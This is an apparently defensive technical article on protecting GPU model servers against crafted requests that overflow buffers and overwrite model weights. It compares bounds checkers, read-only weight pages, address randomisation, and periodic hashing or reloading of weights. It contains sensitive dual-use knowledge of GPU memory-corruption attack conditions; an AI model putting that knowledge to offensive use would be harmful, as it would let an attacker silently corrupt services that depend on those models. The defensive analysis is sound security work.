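The last row is easy to misjudge because a platform may be described as a place to upload models, but models often come with custom code. A customer who can add a GPU kernel can run whatever they like on the card, so an operator should check what the platform executes, whatever the upload is called.

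Operators can also let in outside code even if they have no outside customers. A package that a developer downloads, or a program that an AI agent writes and runs on the GPU, has the access these attacks require. If either runs on the same GPU as the photograph site's classifier, the site has a possible co-tenant, even though its visitors can still only send pictures.

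## Which defences remove which assumption?

The attack by Guo and colleagues assumes that a stranger can send a request, that the request can reach a memory bug, that the weight layout is known, and that the weights stay loaded. An operator who removes any one of these conditions stops the attack or limits its damage. Even if a request reaches a bug, the GPU could in principle block the write.

### Limiting what strangers can send

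A public service has to accept requests from people it doesn't know, but it can require them to open an account. An attacker can open one too, but the operator can then block the account or limit its request rate. At ten requests a minute, one account would take 36 days to make the roughly 524,000 attempts needed to guess a randomised code address.

Limits on the size and shape of inputs would have blocked the bug that Guo and colleagues planted, because it depends on an input being too long. Such limits add almost no overhead but are easy to set badly. Some of the bugs that Ghosh and colleagues found occur only when an input is too small, so a service needs a minimum as well as a maximum. The operator also has to limit the size of a batch, not just each request. A picture of 4,000 by 4,000 pixels has 48 million colour values, far below the 2.1 billion at which a 32-bit integer overflows,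 but a batch of 45 such pictures exceeds that limit.

A more thorough defence is to convert every input to a fixed size before it reaches the process that holds the weights. The photograph site can do this on the CPU. A service that needs the GPU's speed can resize inputs in a separate GPU process. Each GPU process has its own page table, so the resizing kernel's addresses don't map to the classifier's weights. The resizing process then sends the classifier 150,528 numbers, or about 600 KB, which takes 20 microseconds over a 30 GB/s link. The extra process also uses some GPU memory and shares GPU time with the classifier.

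This arrangement has two weaknesses. First, an attacker who takes over the resizing process can't reach the weights, but might alter the resizing code and corrupt later users' images, because GPU code pages are writable. Restarting the process often would limit the damage, and restarts are quick because there are no weights to load. Second, the classifier's kernels still process values chosen by untrusted users. If a kernel used an unchecked input value as an array index, fixing the input size would not prevent an out-of-bounds access.

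### Checking every access against its buffer

A bounds checker records where each buffer starts and how long it is, then compares each memory access with that record. An access is valid if

base ≤ address and address + width ≤ base + size

where the base is the buffer's first address and the width is the number of bytes accessed. Suppose a prepared picture occupies 602,112 bytes starting at address 10,000. A four-byte write to address 612,108 fills the last four bytes of the buffer and passes. A write to 612,112 is just past the end and fails, so the checker can stop the kernel before anything changes.

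The canary tools GMOD and clARMOR offer less protection. They place a known value on each side of every buffer and periodically check whether it has changed. They would detect the write to 612,112, but only afterward. If a faulty kernel instead wrote to position 200,000 of the picture, which has only 150,528 positions, the write would land at address 810,000, past the canary, and the tool would report nothing.

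Looking up the record for every access would be slow. *GPUArmor* (Ibn Ziad, Damani and colleagues, 2025) describes how cuCatch, an earlier software tool, reduces the number of lookups. When a kernel starts, cuCatch looks up the bounds of each buffer passed to the kernel and attaches them to the buffer's pointer, the variable that holds its address. Any address the kernel calculates from that pointer keeps the same bounds, so cuCatch doesn't need to look them up again.

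*Let-Me-In* (Lee, Chung and colleagues, 2025) describes a hardware design that doesn't need the record. It rounds the size of every buffer up to a power of two, so the picture's 602,112 bytes become 1,048,576, and starts the buffer at a multiple of that size. Rounding any address inside the buffer down to a multiple of 1,048,576 then gives the base, so the pointer only has to store the size, in a few of its unused bits. The GPU checks each new address when the program calculates it. The write to position 200,000 would pass this check, but it would land in the buffer's own padding and do no harm.

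The table compares the main tools. The costs for CuSafe and GPUArmor come from their own developers, and Lee and colleagues list the rest.

| Tool | Requires | Average running time | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute Sanitizer | Existing GPU | 72 times as long | Far too slow for live use |
| GMOD | Existing GPU | 3.06 times as long | Writes that jump over the canary |
| clARMOR | Existing GPU | 1.48 times as long | Writes that jump over the canary |
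| cuCatch | Existing GPU | 19% longer | Does not catch every error |
| CuSafe | Existing GPU | 13% longer | Still a noticeable cost |
| GPUArmor | New hardware | 2.3% longer | Leaves local memory to software |
| GPUShield | New hardware | 0.8% longer | Reliably tracks only 128 buffers |
| Let-Me-In | New hardware | 0.2% longer | Incomplete protection for freed memory |

The researchers tested different programs, so small differences in the table mean little. Even the figures for a single tool vary widely. Guo and colleagues describe the overhead of canary tools as minimal, which doesn't fit the figure of 3.06 for GMOD. Ghosh and colleagues report that cuCatch can make a program take up to 3.2 times as long. Ibn Ziad and colleagues report that it also needs 12.5% more memory.

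CuSafe is the most plausible choice for a live service today. In *CuSafe*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues measured its speed on 44 programs, including two Llama models with 7 and 8 billion weights. At the average slowdown, a service that now needs 100 GPUs would need about 113. CuSafe used only 0.3% more memory. The software is open source, and its project page shows it catching an out-of-bounds access on an RTX 5090, a Blackwell card.

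The hardware designs add much less overhead, but manufacturers would have to change the GPU first, and Ghosh and colleagues note that they may never do so. The designs differ in whether they would catch the planted bug, which overflows an array on a thread's stack. According to Lee and colleagues, GPUShield treats the whole stack as one object, so it would probably miss an overflow from the array into the return address. GPUArmor concentrates on global and shared memory because none of the 28 kernels that Ibn Ziad and colleagues studied used local memory, which holds the stack. Let-Me-In protects individual arrays on the stack, so it should catch the overflow.

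#### What bounds checkers overlook

Programs often reserve one large region of memory and divide it into several buffers themselves. Ghosh and colleagues found that existing run-time tools track only the bounds of the whole region, so they miss a write that runs past the end of one buffer into the next. PyTorch also hands out GPU memory from large reserved regions. If it placed an image and some weights in the same region, a checker would need the boundaries PyTorch sets within that region to protect the weights.

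Run-time checkers such as Compute Sanitizer miss errors that the test inputs don't trigger, so developers should combine them with a fuzzer such as GPU-Fuzz or with SCuBA, the source-code analyser by Ghosh and colleagues. SCuBA adds no overhead to a running service, but operators can't use it on libraries without source code. Blockchain News reports that CUDA 13.1 added a compiler option that attaches bounds to pointers, which lets Compute Sanitizer run faster and miss fewer errors.

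On a live server the attacker's own request triggers the bug, so a run-time checker could stop it. The server would then probably crash, and the attacker could keep it offline by repeating the request, but an outage is still better than wrong answers that nobody notices.

### Making the weights read-only

A model server doesn't need to change its weights after loading them. A read-only bit in the GPU's page table would prevent such changes, but NVIDIA's driver left it unset when Guo and colleagues examined it. The bit took effect even when they set it while a program was running.

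Making the weights read-only would prevent an overflow from a neighbouring buffer, injected code or reused code from changing them, even if the attacker knew every address. The protection should barely slow the server, because the GPU uses the page table anyway. Since it applies to whole pages, the server would have to keep weights on separate pages from buffers that change. With 2 MB pages, ResNet-18 would need 23 pages and leave part of the last one unused.

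NVIDIA already offers functions that control access to GPU memory. *Introducing Low-Level GPU Virtual Memory Management* explains that a program can reserve a range of addresses, connect physical memory to it and then set the access rights. A new range starts with no access, and any attempt to use it causes an error. NVIDIA's example then opens the range for reading and writing. *Virtual Memory Management*, a chapter of NVIDIA's CUDA manual, describes the function that sets these rights as setting access flags for each device.

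The driver can block all access to a range of GPU memory. It is less certain that an operator can block writes while still allowing reads. NVIDIA's experimental crash-recovery system maps shared weights as read-only, which suggests that the driver accepts read-only mappings. Operators can test this by making a spare buffer read-only and running a kernel that tries to write to it. If the write fails, the server could load its weights and make them read-only before accepting requests. The server would first need a different way to allocate memory for weights, because the ordinary allocation functions don't offer this control.

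Marking CUDA memory as "read mostly" does not protect it from being overwritten. The setting only helps the driver decide where to keep copies. According to Ubuntu's *CUDA_UNIFIED* manual page, a write to such memory still succeeds and makes the other copies invalid.

Read-only weights also leave the bug in place. An attacker could still run injected code, which might change other users' intermediate results or the GPU code that does the arithmetic. NVIDIA's driver could prevent changes to the code by setting the same bit on code pages. To stop the GPU from executing data, NVIDIA would have to add a new permission to the page-table format, and attackers could still reuse existing code. An attacker who took over the host program could make the weights writable again.

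### Hiding the addresses

Guo and colleagues recommend that NVIDIA compile its driver library so that address randomisation can move it. Newer drivers already seem to randomise the library's address on machines without virtualisation, so operators should update. vGPU makes randomisation ineffective, but those who rent or own a whole GPU can do without vGPU.

Operators who do need vGPU could have the server randomise the weights' location. Each time it starts, the server could pick a random starting address and pass it to the function that reserves an address range, although NVIDIA describes this address as a hint that the driver may ignore. CloakLM, the system by Jain and colleagues, could also shuffle the layers. Neither measure moves the code that an attacker might want to reuse.

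Randomisation adds little overhead, but it gives little protection against a plain overflow into adjacent weights, and an attacker can defeat it with a leaked address. It is more useful for making an attacker's first attempt cause a crash, provided that someone investigates it.

### Checking and replacing the weights

If the other defences fail, an operator can still shorten the time that corrupted weights stay in use, for example by regularly comparing a fingerprint of the weights with one taken from the correct weights. The fingerprint should come from a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256. A plain sum of the weights would catch most accidental changes, but an attacker with a controlled write could raise one weight and lower another by the same amount, leaving the sum unchanged.

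A fingerprint of the weight file often can't be used to check the weights in GPU memory, because many servers rearrange or quantise weights while loading them. The operator can instead fingerprint GPU memory after loading and before the first request. This fingerprint should be stored where the server's kernels can't write, preferably on another machine, since a GPU kernel can sometimes reach host memory too.

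#### Hashing on the GPU

CPUs are slow at hashing large models, so Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, propose hashing them on the GPU. Their method splits a model into chunks and hashes many chunks in parallel. It then builds a Merkle tree by combining the hashes and hashing them again, level by level, until one value remains. Changing a single weight changes the final value, and the lower levels show which chunk changed. After fine-tuning, the system needs to recompute only the branches that contain changed weights.

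The Intel researchers wrote the code for Intel GPUs but say it can also run on other vendors' GPUs. They report that moving the check to the GPU reduces the time for a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds. Elsewhere they give less than a millisecond per gigabyte, which would be under a tenth of a second for 100 GB. That would mean hashing more than 1 TB per second, close to the maximum rate at which many GPUs can read from memory. Operators should time the check on their own hardware before planning around either figure.

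Spoczynski and Melara estimate that a CPU would need 50 to 100 hours to hash 10,000 models of 50 GB each. That is 1.4 to 2.8 GB/s, or 5 to 10 seconds for a language model with 14 GB of weights. Copying the weights from the GPU back to the host would add about half a second. An hourly check is therefore practical even without hashing on the GPU.

This defence's threat model explicitly includes buffer overflows that change weights in GPU memory after an initial check. But its PyTorch example hashes the model file before loading it, so it never examines the weights in device memory. Another example command rechecks a running model every 30 seconds, which is closer to what is needed to detect this attack. The design assumes that the GPU's execution environment is trustworthy, but an attacker who can run injected code there might also tamper with the checking code.

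#### The gap between check and use

A clean result means the weights were correct when the check read them. A request that arrives a second later can still corrupt them, and the server will use the corrupted weights until the next check. At 50 requests a second, an hourly check allows up to 180,000 bad answers, or 90,000 on average if the corruption happens at a random moment. An attacker who notices a brief slowdown every hour can corrupt the weights just after a check and cause close to the maximum number of bad answers. Checking at irregular intervals makes this timing harder. Checking every 30 seconds reduces the maximum to 1,500 and the average to 750.

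Horvath and colleagues suggest running checks while the GPU is idle, or checking only the layers that matter most for safety. Checking only those layers is risky if the attacker can choose a different one. Rotating the checks through the whole model takes no more computation and eventually covers every layer.

*SILK* (2026) describes an accelerator for quantised language models that verifies data as it arrives from memory and holds back its output until verification is complete. It stores the check data in the least significant bits of the numbers themselves. This would prevent the accelerator from releasing results based on altered data, but operators can't add it to the GPUs they already have.

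#### Reloading on a schedule

An operator can also replace the weights at regular intervals without checking them. For a small model, this takes less time than hashing. Copying ResNet-18's weights from host memory takes about 1.5 milliseconds, so doing it every minute would use 0.0025% of the time. Copying a 14 GB model takes about half a second, which is 0.013% of an hour.

The operator has to reload the weights from a clean source. A plain reload destroys the evidence of an attack, but by comparing the old weights with the new ones first, the operator would learn that the server has a bug. Neither reloading nor hashing the weights would reveal altered GPU code, such as the disabled branch in GPUBreach, so an occasional full restart is worthwhile too.

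### Why partitioning, confidential computing and ECC help little

Most of the protections that seem relevant to this attack, and that operators may already pay for, keep outsiders away from the server's memory. But in this attack the faulty write comes from the server's own kernel, which has permission to use that memory.

**Partitioning** divides a GPU among customers. NVIDIA's vGPU does this for virtual machines, and its Multi-Instance GPU feature gives each part of a card its own share of memory. Either can keep an attack from spreading to another customer, but neither separates the faulty kernel from the weights, which are in the same partition. Guo and colleagues carried out their attack inside a vGPU.

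**Confidential computing** protects a program from the owner of the machine it runs on. Jain and colleagues explain that on recent NVIDIA GPUs it encrypts traffic between the host and the GPU and denies the cloud provider access to GPU memory. They put the added delay at roughly 10% to 20%. It does not block a crafted request, which the server decrypts and processes like any other. Ibn Ziad and colleagues also note that attackers can exploit memory errors inside such protected environments. The protection may also make the weights harder to check, because a monitor outside the environment can no longer read them.

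**ECC** corrects bits that change without a write, so it helps against Rowhammer, although GPUThor has shown that it can fail. It does not help when a kernel writes a wrong value over a weight, because the hardware computes new check bits for every write, intended or not, and those bits match the wrong value.

### Choosing defences for two services

#### A public image service with its own kernels

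Suppose a company uses ResNet-18 to classify photographs sent by strangers. It accepts pictures of any size and resizes them on the GPU with a kernel its own developers wrote. It has one GPU and receives 50 requests a second. This service resembles the one Guo and colleagues attacked, because strangers control the image dimensions passed to a kernel that few people have tested.

The company should first move resizing out of the GPU process that holds the weights. The CPU can do the resizing if it is fast enough. Otherwise, a separate GPU process can do it and pass on only 224-by-224-pixel images. The company could run that process under CuSafe and leave the classifier at full speed. If resizing takes a tenth of the GPU's time, slowing it by 13% adds only 1.3% to the total.

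The kernel's developers have its source code, so they can also analyse it with SCuBA. They should run it under Compute Sanitizer with awkward images, including some only one pixel wide, and with the largest batch the server allows. These tests take developers' time but don't slow the live service.

The weights are small enough to compare and replace every minute. A successful attack would then affect at most 3,000 answers, or 1,500 on average. Making the weights read-only would be better still, but the company would have to change PyTorch's memory allocation and maintain that change, so it can reasonably leave this until later. Confidential computing would cost more than any of these measures and would not stop the attack.

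#### A text-only language-model service

Suppose a company offers a language model with 7 billion weights through an unmodified copy of vLLM. Customers send only text, and four replicas share 50 requests a second. The CPU already turns the text into tokens, so preprocessing it in a separate process would add little protection. Customers still influence request length, batch size and the order in which requests arrive.

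Installing updates quickly matters most here, because the company didn't write the kernels and many other people are looking for bugs in them. Versions 0.27.0 and later fix all the vLLM flaws described earlier. The company should turn off features it doesn't use, such as prompt embeddings, image input and speculative decoding. It should also require accounts and limit both request length and the total number of tokens in a batch.

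Running CuSafe on every replica would take about 13% more GPUs, which is hard to justify while nobody has published a text request that makes a vLLM kernel overwrite weights. The company could instead run one test server under CuSafe and send it a copy of real traffic, if its privacy rules allow. If someone publishes such a request, CuSafe could protect the live replicas until a fix is ready.

Fingerprinting each replica's 14 GB of weights every hour is a sensible minimum. If an attacker corrupted one of the four replicas, it would give at most 45,000 answers before the check detected the change, and 22,500 on average. When a check fails, the company should take that replica out of service, save a copy of its memory for investigation and start a new replica from the original weight file. It should also check the other three immediately, because the attacker may have sent them the same request.

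Read-only weights would also benefit this service more than the image service. Copying its model takes half a second, compared with a millisecond or two for the image model, so frequent replacement is less attractive. Its 14 GB of weights also fill thousands of memory pages with almost no wasted space. If the write test succeeds on the company's driver, vLLM's developers would ideally add read-only weights as an option so that each operator doesn't have to maintain a private version.
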